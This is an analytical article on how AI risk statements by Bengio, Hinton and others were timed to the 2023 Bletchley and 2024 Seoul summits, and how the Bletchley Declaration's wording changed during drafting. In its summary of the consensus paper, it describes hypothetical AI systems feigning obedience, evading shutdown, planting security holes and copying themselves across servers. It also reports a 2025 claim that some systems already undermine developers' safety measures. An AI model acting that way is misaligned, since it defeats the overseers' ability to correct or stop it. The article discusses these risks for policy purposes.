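# How scientists timed AI risk statements to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

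## The summits, the statements and their dates

In October 2023 and May 2024, leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers published three statements on the dangers of advanced AI, each no more than eight days before an international summit on the subject. The summits were the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024. The researchers asked for laws, inspections and a large shift of research money towards safety. Governments at both summits agreed to non-binding texts, and officials already had a draft of the Bletchley text eight days before the first statement came out.

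### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

The British government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the Bletchley summit to discuss the most capable AI models and the harm they might do. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) singled out two kinds of risk, which were misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to national governments. Officials planned for around 100 participants. About 150 came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

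On the summit's opening day, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which is not legally binding. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to study the risks together. Each country remained free to regulate according to its own circumstances. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, commented that afternoon in Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that governments appeared to have agreed principles for cooperation but no roadmap. That seems right, because the text contains many resolutions and encouragements but no deadlines apart from a promise to meet again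 in 2024.

The second day was smaller and more practical. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The countries at the summit also backed an international "State of the Science" report on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both October statements, to chair the report's writing group.

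### Seoul, 21–22 May 2024

The Seoul summit was planned as a follow-up to Bletchley. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea had agreed at Bletchley to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to host the next full summit. The leaders met online on the evening of 21 May, for an hour and 42 minutes by the times in *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Japanese prime minister took part by video message, and Australia joined only in the resulting document.

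Ten countries and the EU put their names to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). These same governments had met the companies on the second day at Bletchley. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and they gave much of the text to the last two.

Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) set out a programme for 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed the resulting Seoul Ministerial Statement. Chinese representatives joined the discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories.

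The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is longer and more specific than the leaders' text. In it, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight. They intended to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the French summit. Sixteen companies separately signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May.

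In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that attendance was down from Bletchley and news coverage was "a bit lower", as expected for a smaller event. They also saw some merit in the complaint that the new topics had diluted the focus on safety. The series continued in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

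### The three statements

On 24 October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The consensus paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 24 authors included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who had all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, were also authors.

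The Ditchley statement followed on 31 October. It came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists that Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had convened earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The statement's 19 signatories asked governments to make developers register powerful models and to set "red lines" that would trigger an immediate shutdown. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley listed the signatories in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

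"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a revised and peer-reviewed version of the consensus paper, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024 with 25 authors, again including Hinton, Yao and Kahneman. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford's press office openly linked the paper's release to the Seoul summit, held over the following two days, and wrote that governments had done too little since Bletchley.

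Six people signed both October statements, including all four conveners of the Ditchley meeting. The two documents are therefore not independent verdicts from separate groups of experts, although the Ditchley statement also has signatories, from China and elsewhere, who had not signed the consensus paper.

Unlike a summit, the Ditchley meeting was a track II dialogue, in which people who do not represent their governments discuss international problems. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, note that participants may still have close links to officials, as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. The Ditchley signatories fit that description. They included Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of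 AI, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation with money from the Chinese state. Heide, who co-wrote the guide, also signed the Ditchley statement and was its press contact. The conveners stated that they wanted to "inform intergovernmental processes", so they themselves raised the question of influence on the summit.

### Frontier AI and loss of control

Officials and scientists used the same two terms in all these texts. *Frontier AI* was the British government's name for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition covers different systems as the technology improves; in late 2023 the frontier models were of the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4. Officials also included in the summit's scope some narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task, that might be dangerous. The consensus paper called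 for regulators to concentrate on much the same target, a few very powerful systems "trained on billion-dollar supercomputers".

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues wrote of human intervention becoming ineffective, and thought this could lead to human extinction. The governments at Bletchley wrote less bluntly of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended.

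The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of who influenced whom. British officials used both terms in their introduction to the summit, which listed a public question session on 2 October as upcoming. They had therefore publicly raised concerns about loss of control at least three weeks before the consensus paper appeared.

### The chronology

Two more terms make the dates easier to compare. The *drafting period* is the weeks when governments can still change a declaration's wording. *Lead time* is the number of days between a statement's publication and the event or deadline it is meant to influence.

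A statement's lead time depends on which date it is measured to. Newspapers probably care most about the summit's opening, while diplomats negotiating the wording care about the end of the drafting period. The best public evidence for when drafting was due to end at Bletchley is a Bloomberg report by Milligan and Deutsch (2023), *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. It described a draft communique of 16 October and a separate document in which officials aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October. The table counts lead times to the first day of each summit and, for Bletchley, also gives the time between each event and the 25 October target.

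| Date | Event | Days before the summit opened | Position relative to the 25 October target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 October 2023 | Date on the draft communique, which already contains the word "catastrophic" | 16 | 9 days before |
| 19 October 2023 | Bloomberg reports the draft | 13 | 6 days before |
| 24 October 2023 | **Consensus paper** | 8 | 1 day before |
| 25 October 2023 | Officials' target for final wording; Britain publishes a discussion paper on frontier AI risks | 7 | same day |
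| 26 October 2023 | Sunak gives a speech on AI and the summit | 6 | 1 day after |
| 27 October 2023 | Britain publishes a paper on safety processes for AI developers; leading companies publish their safety policies | 5 | 2 days after |
| 31 October 2023 | **Ditchley statement** | 1 | 6 days after |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley summit opens; governments agree the Declaration | 0 | 7 days after |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit closes with the testing plan and support for the scientific report | – | 8 days after |
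| 20 May 2024 | **Science version** | 1 | – |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul summit opens; leaders agree the Seoul Declaration; companies sign their commitments | 0 | – |
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement; Seoul summit closes | – | – |

If officials kept to their target, a government that read the consensus paper when it came out on Tuesday had until Wednesday to propose a change and persuade other governments to accept it. The Ditchley signatories published after the target date. Drafting may have continued past that date, however. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the text was still open to change, though their source thought it close to final.

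The gap was even shorter before Seoul. The Science version came out one day before the leaders' session and two days before the ministers signed their statement, so delegations had almost no time to act on it.

### Three things the timing might gain

A statement published just before a summit could bring its authors press coverage, a place on the agenda or words in the declaration. It could achieve one of these and fail completely at another, so each needs its own evidence, even though people often group them together as "influence".

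Press coverage is the easiest effect to establish. The stronger evidence comes from news stories that treat the summit as a reason to write about the statement. On 24 October, Reuters reported in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) that the paper came a week before the summit. A reporter for the technology site VentureBeat went further and called the proposals significant because they came in the run-up to Bletchley. Such stories show that the date gave journalists a reason to write, but not whether anyone in a negotiating team took notice or how many stories there would have been in a quiet week.

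Agenda-setting is influence over which problems officials and the press treat as important, as distinct from influence over what governments decide. Britain published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, 50 days before the consensus paper, and the first was a shared understanding of frontier AI risks. The delegates' discussion of those risks in November is therefore no evidence that the October statements set the agenda. Better evidence would be a session, commissioned study or proposal that officials added after the statements were published and that resembles something the scientists had asked for, ideally with an official saying where the idea came from.

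At the end of Bletchley, the UK government recorded a list of "more ambitious policies", which included a suggestion that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its safety had been proven. The participants put the idea off to later summits. Bengio had made a similar demand of developers in the Ditchley press release, but the idea had other advocates, so the resemblance is at most suggestive of his influence.

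Influence on the Declaration's wording is the hardest kind to achieve but the easiest to test, at least where a draft survives. Wording suggests influence if it is missing from the draft of 16 October, appears in the Declaration of 1 November and is close to something in one of the statements. A negotiator's account would still help, because delegations have their own reasons for changing a sentence. "Catastrophic" fails this test because officials had written it into the draft before either October statement was public. Demands that never reached the final text are also informative, and the Declaration contains no spending target, let alone one of a third.

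The chronology can set limits on what publication achieved, but none of these tests would detect advice that the same scientists gave in private. British officials began formal talks with countries and AI companies in early September and arranged four preparatory events between 11 and 25 October with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. A signatory who spoke to an official in those weeks might have influenced the draft independently of the published statement.

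## How the two October 2023 statements were prepared and released

### Who wrote the consensus paper

The consensus paper's author list begins with three Turing Award winners and ends with two much less famous researchers, Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Oxford and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. An asterisk marks Brauner and Mindermann as equal contributors, which suggests they did much of the drafting. Most of the 24 people listed were computer scientists, but the list also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the law professor Gillian Hadfield.

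All 24 signatories listed only universities or research institutes as their affiliations. Russell told TIME that they had wanted to offer clear thinking on AI safety, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". "Reasonably" was a fair qualifier, because Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley was also president and chief scientist of Covariant.ai, a robotics company, and Dawn Song had founded a firm called Oasis Labs. But nobody signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although the heads of all three had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised in May 2023.

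Four authors worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Xue and Gao also sat on a government expert committee on AI governance, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The committee belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and a vice minister from the ministry spoke for China at Bletchley. The newsletter contains no evidence that either man advised the delegation, but both had a way to reach Chinese officials other than through a website or newspaper.

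### The argument of the consensus paper

Bengio and colleagues began by describing how quickly AI had progressed. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later its successors were writing software and advising on intellectual topics. The group saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and noted that AI was already helping programmers build the next systems. They also thought technology companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. In a note, they compared the $113.8 billion that Google's parent company held in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022 with the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive had put at more than $100 million.

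That comparison suggests that money was unlikely to limit training runs soon. It does not show that larger runs would produce the abilities the authors feared, and they admitted that nobody knew how long the missing capabilities would take to develop. So they concluded only that people should take seriously the possibility that general-purpose AI would outperform humans in many critical domains within that decade or the next.

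"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" warned that if highly advanced AI systems arrived and developers handled them carelessly, the systems would deepen injustice, destabilize societies and weaken people's shared sense of what is real. Criminals and terrorists could use them for large-scale attacks, and a few powerful actors could use them for automated warfare and pervasive surveillance. The paper described misinformation and discrimination as harms already occurring. It rejected the idea that governments had to choose between addressing present and future dangers, because both often have similar causes and remedies.

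The argument about loss of control concerns autonomous AI systems, which can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not such a system, but developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and operate other software. A more autonomous successor might have harmful goals because someone built them in, or acquire them by accident, since nobody knew how to make an AI system's behaviour reliably match complex human values. Bengio and colleagues imagined such a system winning people's trust, acquiring money, planting security holes in the code it helped to write and copying itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do.

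They also described a less dramatic way to lose control. Once AI systems work faster and more cheaply than people, companies, governments and armies might leave decisions to them and cut back on human checking, because anyone who refused would fall behind. This scenario rests on far fewer assumptions, since it requires only ordinary competition and no scheming machine. The evidence for scheming machines was thin in 2023, which they partly conceded by introducing feigned obedience and the evasion of shutdown mechanisms as examples of failures "so far seen only in theoretical models". The evidence has since changed. In July 2025 a group that included Hinton, Yao, Russell, Hadfield and Xue met in Shanghai. The resulting statement, published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series of meetings that began at Ditchley, warned that some existing systems already had both the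 ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures.

Finally, the authors argued that safety work was lagging. Researchers could test large models only by trial and error and could not see how the models reached their decisions. Developers discovered some abilities only during training, or well after release. More capable systems would also be better at exploiting gaps in oversight, for instance by producing false but convincing answers. Even if researchers solved these problems, the authors wrote, governments would lack the institutions to prevent misuse and enforce safe practice.

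### What the consensus paper demanded

The demand for a third of AI research budgets was the easiest for journalists to repeat. Bengio and colleagues gave no calculation for the fraction, which is probably best read as a statement of priorities rather than an estimate of what the research would cost.

Most of the other demands were meant to give regulators more information. Developers would have to register their models and report incidents, the law would protect whistleblowers, and officials would monitor the use of supercomputers. Regulators would also get access to advanced systems before release to test whether a model could replicate itself, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Developers and owners of frontier models would be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The authors wanted to exempt academic research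 and small, predictable models from most of these requirements.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" recommended stricter measures for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that might circumvent human control. It said governments should be ready to license their development, to pause it if worrying capabilities appeared, and to require security that could withstand state-backed hackers. Until regulations were in place, companies should publish "if-then commitments", stating which safety measures they would take if one of their models turned out to have a specified dangerous capability.

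Licensing was the most contested of these proposals. Some developers and commentators warned that it would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. That addresses the worry about small firms that make small models, but a newcomer building a frontier model would still face the same requirements as Google with far less money. Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year. The comparison shows that new businesses can still enter a regulated market, though getting permission to run a cafe presumably costs much less than satisfying a regulator about a frontier model.

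The paper exists in two slightly different versions. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, hosts the shorter and probably earlier one, in which governments must be ready to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". In the longer version on arXiv, a public server for research papers, Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to halt deployment and to restrict the autonomy of AI systems in key roles in society. They also expected companies to prove that they could hold the risks to an acceptable level. The difference matters for tracing the paper's influence, because participants at Bletchley discussed a similar burden of proof, and a delegate who had read only the shorter version could not have got the idea from it.

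### The release on 24 October

Bengio and colleagues published the paper on its own website as a downloadable PDF, with a separate policy supplement. They marked the arXiv version as "Forthcoming" and posted it on 26 October, one day after the officials' target for settling the Declaration. Because they first published the paper themselves, they could choose the date instead of waiting for a journal to send it to reviewers and set one.

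The supplement was for readers in government. According to *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023), from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, it recommended oversight of frontier models, a licensing system, a registry and whistleblower protection. It also recommended that regulators be able to audit AI development and pause it if necessary. In a summary that CHAI quoted on the day of release, Bengio and colleagues listed rapid job losses, automated misinformation and large-scale cyber and biological threats before loss of control, which they called "a genuine concern". This order seems well suited to officials who might have stopped reading if extinction had come first.

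BetaKit described the paper as a letter, and TIME had to correct a story that had called it an open letter. The confusion is understandable because the paper, like the year's earlier open letters, mattered more for the names attached to it than for the novelty of its proposals. TIME judged that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the policies that had been most popular in a survey of experts that May.

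### The Ditchley meeting and its statement

Four scientists convened the Ditchley meeting. FAR.AI, a non-profit for AI safety research, organised and ran it with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the event. They later founded the Safe AI Forum, which took over the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

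Some of the organisers also signed the statement, including Heide, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, and Russell, who was both a convener and the head of a partner organisation. The press release has 19 names, while IDAIS also counts McGurk as a signatory. Four of the 19 worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The press release gives no affiliation for Karine Perset, but IDAIS now lists her as a division head at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI principles many governments have adopted.

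The signatories based their demands on a shorter and blunter account of the danger. They wrote that users could easily get around the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future systems, they warned, might escape human control altogether. They also worried that even AI systems that do what their makers intend could destabilise existing institutions, a concern the consensus paper touches on only indirectly.

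CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, together with predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The demand for predictions is unusual and rather clever, because a company that repeatedly predicts its own model's behaviour wrongly has shown that it does not understand the model, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

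The proposal for red lines was stricter. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately, and governments would cooperate to keep such shutdowns possible. The signatories did not specify the red lines. Participants at a later meeting in the series, held in Beijing in March 2024, proposed some, including bans on systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously.

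The Chinese version is firmer than the English in two places. In the English, AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese uses *jiang*, "will". In the English, developers are asked to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese, they must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licensing system. These differences may be accidents of translation, but Chinese and British officials would have read somewhat different demands.

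Concordia AI thought the Chinese conveners' standing would make the proposals more appealing in China. It also noted that China already registered algorithms and reviewed their security, although those rules did not focus on the dangers of frontier models. For Chinese officials, registration would therefore have extended a familiar system.

### When the Ditchley group met

The organisers' announcements do not give the days of the Ditchley meeting. In its press release of 31 October, CHAI wrote only that the meeting "took place earlier this month". IDAIS lists the event under 31 October, but that must be the date of the announcement. The same page gives the actual meeting dates for the later events in Beijing and Venice, so a reader could easily mistake 31 October for the date of the Ditchley meeting.

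The group therefore met between 1 and 30 October, and the participants finished the statement at most 30 days before its release. The gap may have been much shorter, because after the meeting somebody had to collect 19 approvals and settle the wording in two languages. The press release does not give the date when the statement was finished.

The organisers may have held the statement back for the summit, but the known dates do not establish this. If they had a finished text in the first half of October, they could have published it before the British draft of 16 October and given governments more than a week to respond. If the meeting ended in the last week of the month, they could hardly have published before the target of 25 October.

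Sources also differ by a day on when the statement was published. FAR.AI dates its announcement 30 October, CHAI dates the press release 31 October, and the policy archive AGORA gives 31 October for its copy of the statement, IDAIS (2023). Either way, the signatories published after the officials' target and no more than two days before the summit opened.

### How the two statements compare

Thirty-seven people signed at least one of the statements. The six who signed both were Song, Hadfield and the four Ditchley conveners. Hinton and Kahneman, two of the most famous names on the consensus paper, did not sign the Ditchley statement. The table lists the main demands.

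| Subject | Consensus paper | Ditchley statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research money | At least a third of AI research budgets at large technology companies and public funders, for safety and ethical use | At least a third of leading developers' AI research spending, for safety; governments to fund academic and non-profit safety and governance research in at least the same proportion |
| Registration | Frontier models | Creation, sale or use of any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies |
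| Outside checks | Regulators test advanced models before release | Independent third parties audit safety and information security |
| Permission | Licences for exceptionally capable future systems | Developers satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that the most advanced systems will not cross red lines |
| Power to stop | Governments able to pause development | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, and of all its copies |
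| Liability for foreseeable harm | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Worst outcome | "marginalization or even extinction of humanity" | "existential risk to humanity" |

The shared demand for a third of research spending is unlikely to be a coincidence. Six people contributed to both documents, and they were at Ditchley the same month the consensus paper was nearing publication. One group may have taken the figure from the other, or both may have taken it from another source. Either way, an official who saw the same fraction twice within a week was probably seeing one proposal rather than two independent estimates.

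In the consensus paper, "red line" describes capabilities that companies should name in advance in their voluntary commitments, whereas at Ditchley it meant a legal limit, with a compulsory shutdown for any system that crossed it.

Of the two statements, only the Ditchley one uses the word "existential". An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Bengio and colleagues wrote of extinction without using the adjective, so the difference is more in tone than in substance. Tone may still have affected who was willing to sign. Abbeel, who had not signed the open letters from earlier in the year, told TIME that the cautiously optimistic tone of Bengio and colleagues' paper suited him better than the letters' more alarming tone. The Ditchley organisers also varied their tone. Their press release described the aim as preventing "worst-case outcomes",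 and FAR.AI added on its own website that these included human extinction.

### Was the timing deliberate?

There is direct evidence linking the Ditchley statement to the summit. CHAI's press release opened with "Ahead of the highly anticipated AI Safety Summit", and the participants' stated aims included informing intergovernmental processes. The statement itself does not mention the summit, but the press release made the connection, so the organisers at least wanted journalists to read the statement as news about Bletchley.

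The Ditchley organisers had other aims too. In their guide to such meetings, which has the same date as the press release, Guest and two colleagues gave several reasons for publishing an account of a dialogue. A public text could show that experts in both China and the United States were worried about AI. This might weaken the excuse, on either side, that safety measures are pointless because the rival will not take them. It could also point governments towards particular policies. None of these reasons depended on when the account was published. Guest and his colleagues also expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. Heide co-wrote the guide, so it is reasonable to suppose that the Ditchley organisers thought along similar lines.

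The evidence about the consensus paper is weaker. Russell came closest to explaining its timing when he told TIME that governments had understood the risks and were asking AI researchers what to do. "The statement is an answer to that question," he added. Bengio described its audience as policymakers, the media and the public. Neither mentioned the summit in these remarks, and the paper does not mention it either. The authors may also have had other decisions in mind, since the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act and the US Congress had passed no comparable law.

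In the paper's references, Bengio and colleagues recorded consulting some web pages on 15 September and another on 16 October. They were collecting sources within two weeks of the summit's objectives being published, and were still working on the text eight days before its release. The dates fit a plan to finish before Bletchley, but they could also fit a group that wrote quickly and published when the paper was ready.

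The release on the authors' own website, the policy supplement and Russell's remark make it likely that the authors had the summit in mind, but this is an inference. An account from Brauner or Mindermann of why the group chose 24 October would be better evidence. It is less likely that the group chose the date to change the Declaration's wording. Bloomberg had reported on 19 October that officials hoped to settle the text by the 25th, and anyone aiming at that deadline would have had good reason to publish a rougher paper sooner.

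## How the Bletchley Declaration was drafted, and whether the statements changed it

Officials appear to have met their deadline of 25 October. That day, the Council of the European Union circulated a paper on endorsing the summit text, *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023). Its full title ends with "Final version of the communiqué", which was still the working name for the Bletchley Declaration. The consensus paper had been public for about a day, and the Ditchley group had not yet published anything.

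### From the first talks to a vote in Brussels

Sunak had appointed two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to prepare the summit. Clifford was a technology investor who also chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Black was a civil servant on leave. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, he had been Britain's "sherpa" for the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit.

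Clifford described the preparations to members of Parliament a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He had joined the government's technology department around the end of August. His team spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce every week and later every day, and spent a lot of time with the European Commission, the EU's executive. He also worked with the Chinese government. In a later ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that he and his colleagues went to Beijing and found people there much more willing to talk than the British had expected.

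The earliest draft with a known date is from 16 October. Attendees received it with other papers, and Milligan and Deutsch reported from these that the European Commission already wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and a summit approach that fit the EU's own AI legislation. Some of the bargaining was therefore probably over before the draft went out.

After 25 October, EU governments had little opportunity to change the text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) asked the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels to decide at their 27 October meeting whether governments should vote in writing. The representatives agreed. In the Council's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), its secretariat asked each government to answer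 "YES or NO" by 5 p.m. on Monday 30 October. A government could attach a statement, but the secretariat did not invite amendments.

All delegations voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023). That notice has the same document number as the "final version" of 25 October, so the governments seem to have approved the text they received that day.

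CHAI released the Ditchley statement on 31 October, the day after the vote. FAR.AI dates it to 30 October, which would still be the day of the vote. Six EU countries and the EU itself were among those that endorsed the Declaration, so any late change of substance would presumably have needed another round of approval in Brussels with less than two days to go. On 1 November the UK Government (2023) announced that countries had "today" reached agreement at Bletchley Park, though for the EU, at least, this was a formality after the vote.

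A delegation that moved quickly could still have used the consensus paper, but it would have had to work out for itself which words in the draft declaration to defend. Bloomberg had already published excerpts from the draft, yet neither group of scientists asked governments to keep, strengthen or remove any phrase in them.

### The leaked phrases and the final ones

The table compares the main phrases Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft with the corresponding phrases in the UK government's published text of the Declaration.

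| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Slightly stronger |
| Where that harm comes from | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" | Weaker |
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise" from them | "Substantial risks may arise" from them | Weaker |
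| The control problem | AI systems may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | More abstract |
| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | Milder |
| Developers with a special responsibility | Those with "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities | Those with "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems | Milder, but testing and evaluations added |
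| What developers should be open about | Plans for "potentially dangerous capabilities" | Plans for "potentially harmful capabilities" | Milder |
| Measuring safety | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Weaker |
| General principle | AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe | Weaker |

Officials had used "catastrophic" before either statement appeared, and the word survived the negotiations. Beside it, "significant" became "serious", which makes the sentence a little stronger. The change may have been made only to avoid repeating "significant", which had replaced "dangerous" before "capabilities" later in the same sentence.

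The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the leaked excerpts and nowhere in the Declaration. All four uses were replaced, which looks like one decision by somebody who objected to the word. The change alters the meaning slightly, because a capability can be dangerous before it has hurt anyone, whereas "capabilities that cause harm" could be read as describing damage already done. "Most significant capabilities" is vaguer still, since an AI system's most significant capability might be designing medicines. Bengio and colleagues used the phrase "dangerous capabilities" on 24 October, when they asked for regulators to test models for them. If the version of 25 October matches the published one, officials were dropping the phrase at almost the same time as the scientists were publicising it.

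The passage on control changed the most. In the draft, officials ranked misuse and control problems above the other risks of frontier AI, and explained that a control problem might involve an AI system trying to gain influence and reduce people's power over it. The Declaration omits both the ranking and the explanation. A minister who read only the final wording could reasonably think it referred to a chatbot that misunderstands its instructions.

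The new wording has some merit. Its final phrase covers an AI system that could do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal without ever seeking influence, a case the draft's phrase missed, and "alignment" is the word researchers themselves use. But the governments dropped the only part of the leaked text that explained why a loss of control might be hard to reverse, namely that the system could resist correction. That part was also the closest to the consensus paper, in which Bengio and colleagues wrote of AI systems influencing "key decision-makers", so dropping it moved the official text away from the scientists on the paper's central subject.

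Replacing "clear" with "appropriate" had a more practical effect. Outsiders can tell whether a model has passed an evaluation if the metrics are clear, but each government can decide for itself what counts as appropriate. Negotiators evidently found the word useful, because it occurs nine times in the Declaration, counting "context-appropriate". It even qualifies the promise to deal with frontier risks, in which the countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

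Some changes went the other way. Officials wrote in the draft sentence that the capabilities of frontier models were not fully understood, and the governments added that they were "therefore hard to predict". The governments also named safety testing and evaluations among developers' responsibilities, which the leaked sentence does not. They included a long definition of the AI "frontier", where the leaked sentence refers only to general-purpose AI and some narrow systems. Clifford told MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the process began, and he counted the shared definition as an achievement.

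### Where the softer wording came from

British officials probably did not ask for the milder language on control, because they went back to stronger language as soon as they were writing on their own. On 9 November the technology department reported, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that attendees had recognised harms from misuse and "loss of control" as particularly pressing. The Declaration does not contain the phrase "loss of control". The day before, Clifford had similarly told MPs that the Declaration dealt with catastrophic risks such as whether AI could help a terrorist build a bioweapon, but it mentions only risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology".

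So the softening most likely came from the negotiation. Clifford nearly confirmed this when he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". He immediately went on to discuss the importance of having China at the table, which could be read as implying that China had insisted on weaker wording.

The other evidence for that is thin. Clifford told ChinaTalk that people in Beijing had sorted AI risks in much the same way as Western safety researchers. When his team visited the Beijing Academy of AI, whose chairman later signed the Ditchley statement, they saw a presentation that covered AI systems copying themselves autonomously, a more alarming idea than anything in the leaked draft. Researchers do not negotiate for the Chinese government, and diplomats may have objected to language that their own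 experts would have accepted, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The European Commission is not an obvious source of the change either. According to Milligan and Deutsch, it wanted the summit to pay attention to cyber-attacks and to the danger of advanced systems escaping control. That leaves the United States and some two dozen other governments, any of which might have disliked a sentence in which software "seeks" influence, a claim that some lawyers and computer scientists would call speculation. Clifford declined to discuss the content of the negotiations, so it is still not known who made the change.

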